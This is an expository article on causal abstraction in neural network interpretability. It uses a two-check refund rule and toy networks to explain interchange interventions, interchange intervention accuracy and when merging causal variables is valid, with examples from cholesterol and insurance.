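# When a neural network computes two documented checks as one: merged variables in causal abstraction

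## Checks, causal models and swapping internal states

Under a shop's written refund procedure, the clerk checks whether the customer bought the item within the last 30 days (check A) and whether the item is still unopened (check B), and grants the refund if and only if both answers are yes. Suppose a neural network replaces the clerk and makes exactly the decisions the procedure calls for. The network has only one relevant internal quantity, which represents "recent and unopened" as a whole, and nothing in it represents "recent" or "unopened" alone. Does the network follow the two-check rule?

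That depends on what counts as following a rule. If reaching the right decisions is enough, the network follows it. But A and B are documented checks, yes-or-no tests that the procedure names as separate steps, and someone who relies on the procedure may expect each of them to have a counterpart in the network. Causal abstraction makes this expectation precise by defining when a simple causal model accurately describes a more detailed system. Researchers have applied the theory to weather patterns, human brains and neural networks. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network by the algorithm it carries out. The central idea is that the algorithm and the network must respond alike when someone changes an intermediate result. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory in the form that the interpretability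 literature now draws on.

### The refund rule as a causal model

A causal model consists of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that fixes its value from the values of other variables. The refund rule needs two input variables, the number of days since purchase and the state of the seal. Three more variables follow from them:

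- A = 1 if the number of days is 30 or less, and 0 otherwise
- B = 1 if the seal is intact, and 0 otherwise
- Y = A∧B, which is 1 (refund) when A and B are both 1, and 0 (no refund) otherwise

This is the fine model, the high-level causal model with one variable for each documented check. To run it, we fill in the inputs and compute A and B, then Y. For an unopened item that the customer bought 40 days ago, A is 0, B is 1 and Y is 0, so there is no refund.

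Interventions turn this flow chart into a causal model. An intervention on a variable replaces its mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism as it was. If we set A to 1 for the same 40-day-old, unopened item, B is still 1, so Y becomes 1 and the refund is granted. The day count stays at 40, because an intervention affects only the variable it sets and those downstream. In real life nobody can make a purchase recent without changing its date, but in the model we can change the result of check A and leave the date alone. We can therefore study the effect of that result separately from everything that normally goes with it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take explanation to consist largely in answers to such "what if things were different" questions. Two models can match on every ordinary run and still differ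 under interventions.

### Four networks with the same outputs

A neural network is also a causal model, but a much larger one. Its variables are units, each holding a number. A unit's mechanism is usually a weighted sum of the units in the previous layer, followed by a simple function. An experimenter can also intervene on a network by overwriting a unit's number partway through a run and letting the remaining layers compute as usual. Weather systems and brains can't be manipulated with the perfect precision that Geiger and colleagues point to in networks.

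Four toy networks for the refund task serve as test cases. Each takes the day count and the seal as inputs and has an output unit that determines whether the refund is granted. To keep the networks small, we assume that an inner unit can compute any function of the two inputs in one step, though a real network might need many neurons for this.

The first network has separate units for A and B, and its output unit grants a refund when both hold 1. The second has one pair unit with a different value for each of the four combinations of A and B (for example, 2A+B). The third has a count unit that holds the number of checks passed, A+B, and its output unit grants a refund when the count is 2. The last has a verdict unit that holds the joint result, A∧B, and its output unit copies that value.

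| Purchase | Separate units | Pair unit | Count unit | Verdict unit | Output of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days ago, unopened | A=1, B=1 | (1,1) | 2 | 1 | refund |
| 5 days ago, opened | A=1, B=0 | (1,0) | 1 | 0 | no refund |
| 40 days ago, unopened | A=0, B=1 | (0,1) | 1 | 0 | no refund |
| 40 days ago, opened | A=0, B=0 | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | no refund |

The count unit is a natural way to compute "and" with arithmetic. A worked example in *Causal Abstraction* computes the conjunction of two binary values by testing whether their sum equals 2. The count network adds only a unit that stores this sum.

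The last column holds for all four networks, so they agree on every possible purchase and no test of outputs can tell them apart. In causal terms, the input-output behaviour of any system is a model with two variables, an input that causes an output, and all four networks share the same two-variable model. Some explanation methods use only this level by design. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a complicated one near an input, gives the same explanation for any two systems with identical behaviour, whatever happens inside them.

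Geiger and colleagues give a similar pair of logic circuits in their 2025 paper. Both take four binary inputs and output whether the first two and the last two have the same relation (both pairs match or both differ). One circuit computes whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then compares the results. The other also computes whether the first two match, but its second inner variable already holds the final answer, which the output copies. Since the two circuits always give the same output for the same inputs, telling them apart requires looking at their inner variables. This requires a way to specify which part of a system corresponds to which step of an algorithm.

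### Alignment and constructive abstraction

An alignment supplies that correspondence. It assigns each variable of the high-level model its own non-empty group of network variables. The groups must not overlap, and any network variables left over go into a remainder that has no counterpart in the high-level model. Each group has a map from its values to the values of its high-level variable. In the network with separate units, one unit goes with A, the other with B, and the output unit with Y, and in every case 1 maps to 1 and 0 to 0. In larger networks, a group may contain many neurons, and many numerical states may map to the same "yes". The map may also be partial. If the unit for A only ever holds 0 or 1, a value of 0.5 need not correspond to anything.

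An alignment is only a proposal, since anyone can draw lines between boxes. What makes it true or false is the condition that defines constructive abstraction. Write *L* for the network and *H* for the high-level model. Let *i* be an intervention on the network, and ω(*i*) the matching intervention on the high-level model, which one finds by translating the new values of a group through its map. Let τ be the map that takes a whole state of the network to a whole state of the high-level model, group by group. Then *H* is a constructive abstraction of *L* under the alignment if, for every intervention *i* that has a match,

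τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*)).

The left-hand side is the result of intervening on the network, running it, and then describing the outcome in high-level terms. The right-hand side is the result of describing the intervention in high-level terms first and then running the high-level model under that intervention. The two results must be equal.

For example, if we give the network with separate units the 40-day-old, unopened item and overwrite its first unit with 1, both units hold 1 and the output is a refund. This translates to the high-level state A=1, B=1, Y=1. The intervention itself translates to "set A to 1", and running the fine model on the same item with that setting gives the same state. The results also agree for every other matched intervention, because this network is the fine model with different labels.

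The condition is demanding because it compares complete high-level states and covers all matched interventions, including several at once. But it doesn't require every connection between groups of neurons to reappear in the high-level model. As Geiger, Lu and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), a densely connected network can therefore have a sparse and readable abstraction.

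### Interchange interventions

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which numbers mean "bought recently", so an experimenter cannot simply write the right value into a group of neurons. The usual solution is to take the value from another run of the network. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the model on one input, the base, while fixing some internal part to the value it has on another input, the source. The experimenter then makes the same swap in the high-level model and compares the results. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) gives another reason for taking values from real runs: for neural networks, it may be more natural to consider only interventions that set variables to values that actually arise in the model.

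Geiger and colleagues explained the method in 2021 with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. In their example, the base input is (1,2,3) and the source input is (4,5,6). If the source's stored sum replaced the base's, the algorithm would output 4+5+3=12, which is not the correct answer for either input. The experimenter then copies the activity at the proposed location from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network outputs 12.

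In the same test for refunds, the base is an item the customer bought 40 days ago and has not opened, so A=0 and B=1. The source is an item the customer bought 5 days ago and has opened, so A=1 and B=0. The shop refuses a refund for both. If we move only A from the source to the base, the fine model has A=1 and B=1, so it predicts a refund. In the network with separate units, the experimenter copies the first unit's 1 into the base run, the second unit stays at 1, and the output unit then signals a refund. Since the shop refuses both original purchases, the network cannot just be repeating its answer to one of them.

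Reading a value off the network gives weaker evidence than a swap. This is commonly done by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the network's internal activity. The 2021 paper describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. A swap changes the output only if later layers use what the experimenter moved.

In a small enough system, one can try every swap. *Causal Abstraction* does this for a network that compares two pairs of shapes. The researchers chose its weights by hand so that it would follow the obvious algorithm, which checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The alignment assigns four neurons of the first hidden layer to each pair check. With three shapes in four positions, there are 81 possible inputs. That makes 6,561 combinations of a base and a source for a swap of one check, and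 531,441 when the two checks come from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues provide code that confirms the condition for all of these combinations.

Language models have too many inputs for that, and they seldom match an algorithm perfectly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. The measure is still in standard use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which examines arithmetic inside a Llama language model, also defines it as a proportion of input pairs.

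A small network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows how IIA can part company with accuracy. It computes the "and" of two binary inputs x₁ and x₂, so it has the same shape as the refund rule. Its two hidden units are

h₁ = x₁cos 20° − x₂sin 20° and h₂ = x₁sin 20° + x₂cos 20°,

and it answers "true" when h₁+h₂ is greater than 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose that h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second. Take (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source, and swap h₁. The high-level model predicts "true", since the first value is now 1 and the second was 1 already. In the network, h₁ arrives from the source as 0.60, h₂ stays at 0.94, and the sum of 1.54 falls short of 1.8. The answer is "false". Working through all sixteen ordered pairs of inputs with these weights,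 this is the only swap of h₁ that goes wrong, so IIA for that variable is 15/16, or about 94%. Still, one failure is enough to rule out constructive abstraction under this alignment.

The result depends on the alignment. Rotating the two hidden values back by 20 degrees gives a new pair of variables that exactly equals the two inputs, and every swap then succeeds. Such an invertible re-description of a network's state in new variables is a translation. A failed swap test may therefore only mean that the experimenter used the wrong variables.

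A high score also needs careful interpretation. In the refund example, take the four kinds of purchase in the table as bases and sources, again giving sixteen ordered pairs, and swap A. In twelve pairs, the fine model predicts the same decision as without the swap, either because the base item is open and gets no refund whatever A is, or because base and source agree on A. Swapping an irrelevant unit, which leaves the network's decision unchanged, would therefore score 75%. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises IIA more generally for using only the high-level model's output and ignoring its variables and mechanisms. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) accept a high IIA as support for a proposed correspondence on the tested pairs, but not as proof of constructive abstraction. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) say that the full definition also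 covers compatible interventions that no swap between two inputs would produce. They add that even a perfect match under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for having found a feature that the network uses.

Under these definitions, the fine model is a constructive abstraction of the network with separate units. In the pair, count and verdict networks, the inputs and output take up every variable except one. An alignment needs separate, non-empty groups of variables for A and B, so these three networks, as they stand, have no alignment with the fine model, and an experimenter cannot swap A alone. The experimenter can still copy the single unit's value from source to base, but only a high-level model with one variable in place of A and B can predict the result.

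## How two checks become one variable

We can simplify the fine model directly into the merged models that fit the pair, count and verdict networks. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe three operations that simplify a causal model: marginalization, variable merge and value merge. They also prove that every alignment amounts to a combination of the three.

### Three ways to simplify a causal model

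Marginalization removes variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. If we marginalize A in the fine model, the decision Y depends directly on the day count, and the shop grants a refund when the count is 30 or less and B is 1. Every decision stays the same, but the model no longer contains a result of check A that we could change. If we also marginalize B, only the inputs and the output remain, and the model describes only the input-output behaviour that all four networks share.

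Variable merge replaces several variables with one whose value is the tuple of their values. The new variable depends on everything the old ones depended on and affects everything they affected. Merging A and B loses no information, because the value (1,0) means that the item passed check A and failed check B. But after the merge, we can no longer set A while B follows its own mechanism.

Value merge keeps the variables but treats several values of a variable as one. Geiger and colleagues explain why this can be useful with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson caused the peck would be misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. If we merge all shades of red into one value, the cause in the model is redness, which determines whether the bird pecks.

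Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, treat the first two operations as edits to the diagram of arrows between variables. Deleting a variable means removing it and drawing arrows from all its causes to all its effects. Merging two variables means pooling their arrows. In models with probabilities, they forbid deleting a variable that has arrows to two others, since it may be the common cause that explains why those two vary together. Check A has only one outgoing arrow, to Y, so this restriction doesn't affect the refund rule.

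*Causal Abstraction* proves that these operations suffice for every alignment (Proposition 40). We first marginalize the variables that the alignment leaves in its remainder. We then merge the variables in each group into one variable whose values are tuples. Finally, we use the alignment's maps to merge those tuples into high-level values. This gives the same result as applying the alignment in a single step.

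Geiger and colleagues work through a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. One hidden unit holds x₁−x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, a second does the same for x₂−x₁, and a third holds x₁+x₂. The output is half the sum of the three. For the inputs 6 and 1, the units hold 5, 0 and 7, and the output is 6. They marginalize the third unit, merge the other two into a pair, and then merge the values of that pair into a yes-or-no variable for whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The simplified model outputs x₁ if so and x₂ if not.

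This model is much easier to read and is right on every ordinary run. The paper presents it as a constructive abstraction of the network, but the two can give different outputs under an interchange intervention. With 1 and 2 as the base and 6 and 1 as the source, copying the pair (5,0) into the base run makes the network output half of 5+0+3, which is 4, while the simplified model switches to "yes" and outputs 1. Proposition 40 therefore gives a way to build a simplified model from any alignment, but we still have to check that the model responds to interventions as the original does.

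### The pair, the count and the verdict

For the refund rule, we first merge A and B into a pair variable P=(A,B). If we treat (1,0) and (0,1) as the same value, P becomes the count N=A+B. If we also treat the counts 0 and 1 as the same, N becomes the verdict V=A∧B. In each model, Y depends on the merged variable just as the output unit depends on the inner unit in the matching network. All three merged models leave the day count, the seal and the decision unchanged, so we don't need to marginalize.

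We check that each merged model is a constructive abstraction by using the fine model in place of the network and assigning A and B to a single group. Let m(a,b) be the merged value for the results a and b. It is (a,b) for the pair, a+b for the count and a∧b for the verdict.

- Without any intervention, both models compute the results of the checks from the same purchase. The fine model has A=a and B=b, the merged model has m(a,b), and both reach the decision a∧b.
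- If we set both checks, to a and b, the fine model again decides a∧b. The matching intervention sets the merged variable to m(a,b). The pair equals (1,1), the count equals 2 and the verdict equals 1 in exactly one case, when a and b are both 1, so the merged model makes the same decision.
- The day count, the seal and Y are the same variables in both models, so setting any of them has the same effect in both.

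Combinations of these interventions need no separate argument, because each variable either holds the value we gave it or follows a mechanism we have already compared. The whole argument depends on the refund rule using A and B only through m(A,B) to determine Y. If anything downstream responded differently to two pairs (A,B) with the same value of m, the merge would fail.

### Which interventions survive

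The merged models make the same decisions as the fine model, but they allow fewer interventions on the checks. In the fine model, we can set each check to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone, which gives eight interventions if we don't count leaving both alone. A merged variable allows one intervention for each of its values, so there are four for the pair, three for the count and two for the verdict. These numbers and the table below come from applying the definitions to the refund rule.

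The gap widens quickly as the number of checks grows. With n checks, the fine model has 3ⁿ−1 interventions on them, while a variable for the whole tuple has 2ⁿ, a count has n+1 and a verdict still has two. With ten checks, the fine model has 59,048 interventions, the tuple has 1,024, the count has 11 and the verdict has two.

The table shows which setting of the merged variable, if any, corresponds to each of the eight interventions on A and B.

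| Fine model | Pair | Count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A=0 | none | none | 0 |
| A=1 | none | none | none |
| B=0 | none | none | 0 |
| B=1 | none | none | none |
| A=0, B=0 | (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| A=0, B=1 | (0,1) | 1 | 0 |
| A=1, B=0 | (1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| A=1, B=1 | (1,1) | 2 | 1 |

The lower half follows directly from the maps. For the upper half, where we set only one check, we need a rule that decides when a low-level intervention has a high-level counterpart. Geiger and colleagues give such a rule in terms of complete states. A complete state assigns a value to every variable, and it may combine values that no ordinary run would produce, such as a day count of 40 with A=1. An intervention *i* on the fine model corresponds to an intervention *j* on the merged model if

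τ(all complete states that agree with *i*) = all complete states that agree with *j*,

where τ translates each state of the fine model into a state of the merged model.

Suppose we set A to 0, so that the item fails check A. B may still be 0 or 1, but the verdict V is 0 either way, because an item that fails one check cannot get a refund. The translated states are therefore all the states with V=0, and the intervention corresponds to setting V to 0.

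If we set A to 1, the verdict V can still be 0 or 1 depending on B, so the intervention doesn't correspond to any one setting of V. For the count N, neither value of A works, because an intervention on N must fix a single number, while setting A to 0 leaves the count at 0 or 1 and setting A to 1 leaves it at 1 or 2. Setting A alone doesn't correspond to a setting of the pair either, since two of the pair's four values remain possible.

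Read literally, the rule gives a wrong match for the verdict. When we set A to 1, the translated states include every state of the verdict model, and these are also the states that agree with no intervention, so the rule matches "set A to pass" with no intervention. For the unopened item that the customer bought 40 days ago, however, setting A to 1 in the fine model leads to a refund, while the verdict model without intervention gives no refund. Under this rule, the verdict model is a constructive abstraction only if we exclude the interventions that set a single check to "pass", an exception that the pair and the count don't need.

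*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* uses a narrower definition that avoids the problem. We first choose which high-level variables to set, then set every low-level variable in their groups. Since A is only part of the group for V, we never compare an intervention on A alone. All four rows in the upper half of the table then read "none", and the verdict model qualifies without an exception. The narrower definition no longer matches A=0 with V=0, but it is a natural choice for interchange interventions because each swap replaces the state of a whole group.

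### How much a definition should demand

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives another example of the same difficulty. Its low-level model has three independent binary variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and its high-level model has two, "X₁ or X₃" and "X₂ or X₃". Setting X₃ to 0 still leaves all four high-level combinations possible, so this intervention is also matched with doing nothing to the high-level model, although it can change the outcome. The match becomes correct if every allowed intervention sets X₃ to 0.

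The example is part of an argument about what should count as an abstraction. Beckers and Halpern begin with exact transformations, which Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017, and tighten the definition step by step.

An exact transformation has one map for states and another for interventions, and the modeller may choose them separately. The modeller also chooses which interventions to allow and how likely each starting condition is. This freedom means that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. If we forbid all interventions and give each model a single starting condition, each model has only one outcome, and we can map one outcome to the other. A uniform transformation rules this out by requiring the match to hold for any probabilities of the starting conditions.

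The separate map for interventions can still hide real differences. In one model, X₂ copies X₁, and in another the two variables are independent. If the allowed interventions set only X₁ in the copying model and set both variables to the same value in the other, the two models are uniform transformations of each other. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the map for states to determine the map for interventions, by the same rule about complete states that we used for the table. They also require every high-level state to have a low-level counterpart, and call the resulting relation an abstraction.

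The modeller of an abstraction can still leave out inconvenient interventions. A strong abstraction must include every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart, and every high-level intervention must be the counterpart of some low-level one. A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables.

The pair and count models meet all these requirements. The verdict model is an abstraction of the fine model if we allow only interventions that set both checks together, but it isn't a strong abstraction, because setting A to 1 again matches doing nothing. It is therefore not constructive under Beckers and Halpern's definition, but it is under the whole-group definition. The definitions differ over which interventions to compare. Under both, the verdict model always gives the right decision when we set both checks.

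The voting example in *Abstracting Causal Models* uses the same kind of grouping on a larger scale. A campaign can run one, both or neither of two advertisements to influence 99 voters. The low-level model has a variable for each vote and one for the total. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33 who respond to the advertisements in the same way. It records only the number of yes votes in each group and whether the proposal wins. Each group total is a count like A+B, but for 33 yes-or-no variables instead of two.

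At first, Beckers and Halpern allow interventions only on the advertisements. They point out that it isn't clear which high-level intervention would correspond to making the third voter vote yes. There is none under the rule about complete states, because fixing that one vote still allows the group's total to be anything from 1 to 33, which is neither a single value nor the full range from 0 to 33. Setting all 33 votes at once does have a high-level counterpart, and the high-level model reduces the roughly 8.6 billion ways of doing this to 34 totals.

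*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* confirms that the grouping is a constructive abstraction when we intervene on whole groups. As with the refund count, this is because the result of the vote depends only on the group totals. A political scientist can therefore use the high-level model to work out what would happen if 20 people in the first group voted yes, but not what would happen if one person changed their vote.

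Merging variables can also make a strong abstraction possible where there was none. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level model is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels. One high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half, and another counts those in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500. Because we can't set each count independently to any value from 0 to 5,000, the model with two variables is not a strong abstraction. A model with a single count for the two halves together is a strong abstraction. The two refund checks don't overlap like this, since an item of any age may be open or unopened.

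Beckers and Halpern suspected that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive. If so, high-level variables that we can set freely would always have separate groups of low-level variables. Englberger and Dhami claim to have counterexamples, such as two concepts that a network encodes along tilted directions across the same two neurons. But to set one concept and leave the other alone, an experimenter has to adjust both neurons by amounts that depend on their current values. In Beckers and Halpern's framework, an intervention only fixes variables at chosen values. The examples therefore require a broader definition of intervention and don't settle the original conjecture.

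### From separate checks to merged ones, but not back

If a network implements the fine model, it also implements every valid merged model, because abstractions compose, a result stated by Geiger and colleagues and in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. If the fine model is a constructive abstraction of the network, and the verdict model is a constructive abstraction of the fine model, then the verdict model is also a constructive abstraction of the network. To get the new alignment, we join the groups for A and B into one, translate its state into values of A and B, and then apply m.

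In the network with separate units, the joint group consists of two units. The verdict is 1 when both units hold 1, and 0 for the other three combinations. To intervene and set the verdict to 0, an experimenter can write any of those three combinations into the units, and the network refuses the refund each time. The verdict model leaves out some of the network's internal structure, but this doesn't make the model wrong.

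The converse is false. The pair, count and verdict networks implement merged models but not the fine model, because a single inner unit cannot provide separate groups for A and B.

The count and verdict units also don't always record which checks an item passed. The count unit holds 1 both for a recent, opened item and for an old, unopened one. An alignment translates each value of a group in only one way, so it cannot translate this 1 as (1,0) in one run and (0,1) in another. The count network therefore doesn't implement the pair model, although the two have the same number of variables. The verdict network doesn't implement the count model, because its unit holds 0 whether an item has passed one check or none. The pair unit holds both results. The only obstacle to implementing the fine model there is that the unit is a single variable, and translating its state into two new variables might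 remove that obstacle.

The next table shows which networks implement which models, when the inputs and the output of each network correspond to those of the model.

| Network | Fine model | Pair model | Count model | Verdict model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pair unit | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Count unit | no | no | yes | yes |
| Verdict unit | no | no | no | yes |

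These results depend on keeping the day count and the seal in the high-level model. Marginalizing them gives a smaller model with inputs A and B and output Y, and the verdict network does have an alignment with that model. The day-count input goes with A, where 30 days or less means "pass", the seal input goes with B, and the verdict unit goes into the remainder. To set A to 1, the experimenter changes the day count from 40 to 5, and the network then grants the refund for an unopened item, as the model predicts. Any network that makes the right decisions would pass this test, because the experimenter changes the purchase without intervening on the network's internal computation.

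## When merging discards something the procedure still needs

The pair, the count and the verdict are all valid merges for the refund rule because nothing except the decision depends on the checks. But written procedures often require more than a decision. A shop that refuses a refund may have to tell the customer why, which it can't determine from a single "pass" or "fail".

### The condition for a harmless merge

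Merging A and B into m(A,B) is harmless if all settings of (A,B) that share a merged value have the same effect on every later variable. Let W be any variable that depends directly on A or B, let f_W be its mechanism, and let c stand for the values of its other causes. The condition is:

if m(a,b) = m(a′,b′), then f_W(a,b,c) = f_W(a′,b′,c), for every W and every c.

Without this condition, (1,0) and (0,1) could share a merged value but lead to different values of W. Setting the checks to either pair would then correspond to the same intervention on the merged model. The merged model gives only one value of W for that intervention, so it would be wrong about at least one of the pairs. When the condition holds, we can compute W in the merged model by picking any setting of the checks that has the right merged value and applying the old mechanism to it.

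Geiger and colleagues give a minimal example of a merge that breaks the condition. Their low-level model has a variable X, which can be 0 or 1 and is 0 unless someone intervenes, and a variable Y, which is always X+2. They merge the two values of X into one, "true", and leave Y unchanged. Without intervention, the original model has one solution, with Y=2. In the merged model, "true" stands for both X=0 and X=1, so the general recipe for building simplified mechanisms allows both Y=2 and Y=3. The merged model therefore has two solutions and is not a constructive abstraction.

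The same fault explains the trouble with the network that finds the larger of two numbers. The merge turned pairs such as (5,0) and (1,0) into the same "yes", although they affect the output differently.

Geiger and colleagues leave it to future work to say exactly when their recipe succeeds. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, answer the question for a closely related definition, in which the two models must agree on probabilities. They call their requirement the abstract invariance condition. Take two complete low-level states v and v′ that translate into the same high-level state. For every group of variables G, and for every value u of the background factors (the unobserved influences that bring chance into the model), the condition requires

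τ_G(f_G(v,u)) = τ_G(f_G(v′,u)).

Here f_G computes new values for the variables in G, and τ_G translates them into a value of the high-level variable. The refund condition is a special case with no randomness and only one merge. The general version also covers models that merge several groups at once. This makes it more lenient in one respect, because a later variable only has to agree after its own merge. If two settings of the checks lead to different values of W, but the high-level model treats those values as one, the difference doesn't violate the condition.

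Xia and Bareinboim prove that some high-level model agrees with the low-level one on all observations, interventions and counterfactuals if and only if the low-level model, or another with the same probabilities, satisfies the condition.

But even when a correct merged model exists, other merged models can be wrong. Another of their examples has the same form as the refund verdict. Patients can take two doses of a drug, A and B, and the researchers merge these into one variable for whether a patient took both. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses, and the drug works only for them. About 85% of patients who took both doses recover, but only 50% would if everyone had to take both.

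A merged model fitted only to reproduce the patient records puts the effect of treatment at 85%. This is wrong because the model leaves out the influence of wealth on both treatment and recovery. Merging the doses didn't cause the error, since recovery depends on them only through A∧B. When Xia and Bareinboim instead derive the merged model from the original mechanisms, it gives the correct 50%.

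### The reason for refusal

Suppose the shop has to give a reason with every refusal. We add a second output to the fine model, the reason R, which depends on both checks:

- (1,1): no reason, because the shop grants the refund
- (0,1): "bought too long ago"
- (1,0): "opened"
- (0,0): "bought too long ago and opened"

The verdict V=0 now covers three settings with three different reasons, so merging the checks into a verdict breaks the condition. A count separates more of the settings, but a count of 1 still covers two with different reasons, so only the pair meets the condition.

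If the shop only has to record how many checks an item failed, the count N is enough, since the number of failures is 2−N. The verdict V is still not enough, because V=0 can mean one failure or two.

A shop may also tell its clerks to stop at the first failed check, starting with the date. Every item that fails check A then gets the reason "bought too long ago", whether or not it is open. We can merge (0,0) with (0,1), but we must keep (1,0) separate. The merged variable has three values, like the count, but it groups the settings differently.

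| Required besides the decision | Settings we can merge | Verdict | Count | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) | valid | valid | valid |
| number of failed checks | (0,1) and (1,0) | not valid | valid | valid |
| first failed check | (0,0) and (0,1) | not valid | not valid | valid |
| full reason | none | not valid | not valid | valid |

In each row, the documented outputs determine the coarsest valid merge, which groups settings of the checks when all their outputs match. Any coarser merge would join two settings with different outputs. Every other valid merge keeps distinctions that no output depends on, as the pair does when the shop only needs a decision. Adding an output can only split groups.

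The outputs also limit what a network can do internally. Suppose all information about the purchase passes through a single inner unit before reaching the outputs, and the network always gives the right decision and the right full reason. Then no two of the four settings of the checks can give the unit the same value, so the unit must hold at least as much information as the pair. We know this from the outputs alone. When the network only had to produce a decision, the outputs couldn't show whether the unit held the pair or just the verdict.

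The argument fails if the network has a second route from its inputs to its output. Suppose a verdict unit determines the decision, while the reason comes straight from the day count and the seal, and both outputs are correct for every purchase. If we give this network the unopened item bought 40 days ago and overwrite the verdict unit with 1, it grants the refund but still gives the reason "bought too long ago". In the fine model, setting both checks to 1 for the same item grants the refund and removes the reason. Because the network's reasons don't depend on its verdict, we cannot describe the network as the fine model with its checks merged.

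### Total cholesterol

When a merge breaks the condition, setting the merged variable is an ambiguous intervention, because several settings of its parts correspond to the chosen value but have different effects. For example, if the model includes a reason for refusal, "set the verdict to fail" doesn't determine which reason the customer gets.

The standard example is total blood cholesterol, which *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses to motivate its definition of exact transformations. Researchers once regarded total cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease, and they put patients on different diets to raise or lower it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced heart disease.

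Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. On the current consensus, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, so a diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can increase the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. The experiments on total cholesterol therefore tested at least two interventions, although they seemed to test one.

Xia and Bareinboim illustrate this with a simple numerical model in which each kind of cholesterol is either low (0) or high (1). A person whose LDL is high and whose HDL is low gets heart disease with probability 0.9. For every other combination, the probability is 0.1. The total is 1 if exactly one of the two is high, but the risk is 0.9 when LDL is set to 1 and HDL to 0, and 0.1 when those values are swapped. A model that contains only the total has to assign a single risk to "total = 1", so it cannot give the correct risk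 for both settings.

This sum groups the four settings the same way as the refund count. The count is harmless when the shop only makes a decision, because (1,0) and (0,1) both lead to a refusal, but the sum of LDL and HDL is harmful because the corresponding settings have opposite effects. Whether a merge is valid therefore depends on what comes after the merged variable, not on the merge formula alone.

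Xia and Bareinboim point out that the difference LDL−HDL would work in their model because it merges (0,0) with (1,1), and both carry a risk of 0.1. By the rule for the coarsest merge, we could keep only a yes-or-no variable for "LDL high and HDL low", since all other combinations carry the same risk. They caution that continuous cholesterol levels would require choosing the groups more carefully.

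### Giving an ambiguous intervention a meaning

Keeping LDL and HDL separate would solve the problem, but it isn't always practical. Researchers may have measured only the total, or they may need to compress thousands of variables into a few without knowing which details will matter later. Recent work has therefore looked for ways to interpret the ambiguous intervention itself.

In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) give an example with three health insurance plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. An insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, but only 0.1 under plan 2. An analyst who merges plans 1 and 2 into "cheap" cannot say what effect a cheap plan has on approval, because the effect depends on which of the two plans it is. Xia and Bareinboim therefore interpret a merged value such as "cheap" as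 a random draw from the low-level settings it could stand for.

The answer depends on which cheap plan people get, which differs between the companies. The first company sells plan 1 to 40% of its customers and plan 2 to 10%, while the second sells plan 1 to 10% and plan 2 to 40%. Xia and Bareinboim treat "set the plan to cheap" as a random choice between plans 1 and 2, in the proportions in which each company normally sells them. At the first company, plan 1 is chosen with probability 0.8, so the chance of approval is 0.8×0.9 + 0.2×0.1 = 0.74. At the second company, that probability is 0.2, so the chance of approval is 0.2×0.9 + 0.8×0.1 = 0.26.

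They prove that a merged model built this way agrees with the low-level model on every question we can ask in high-level terms, if we read each intervention as the corresponding lottery. However, many lotteries are possible, and the choice among them changes the answers. The merged model also needs an extra arrow from the company to approval. The company affects approval only through the plan in the original model, but in the merged model it still affects approval after we set the plan to "cheap", because it influences which cheap plan the customer gets.

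For the refund rule, this lottery leaves "set the verdict to fail" undefined for the items whose verdict it would change. The day count and the seal cause the checks and together determine both results. For example, an unopened item bought 5 days ago passes both checks, so each of the three failing settings has probability zero, and the formula has no proportions with which to weight them.

We could use the shop's overall record instead. If 60% of refused items were refused only for being too old, 30% only for being open and 10% for both, setting the verdict to "fail" would draw one of these three reasons with those probabilities. This gives the intervention a definite meaning, but the procedure requires the correct reason for each customer, and a reason drawn at random may be wrong.

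Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, study the same problem in economics and epidemiology, where treatments such as years of education or calories eaten are sums of many different components. They argue that any claim about the effect of such a total assumes a distribution over its components, stated or not, which they call the aggregate-constrained component intervention distribution (ACID).

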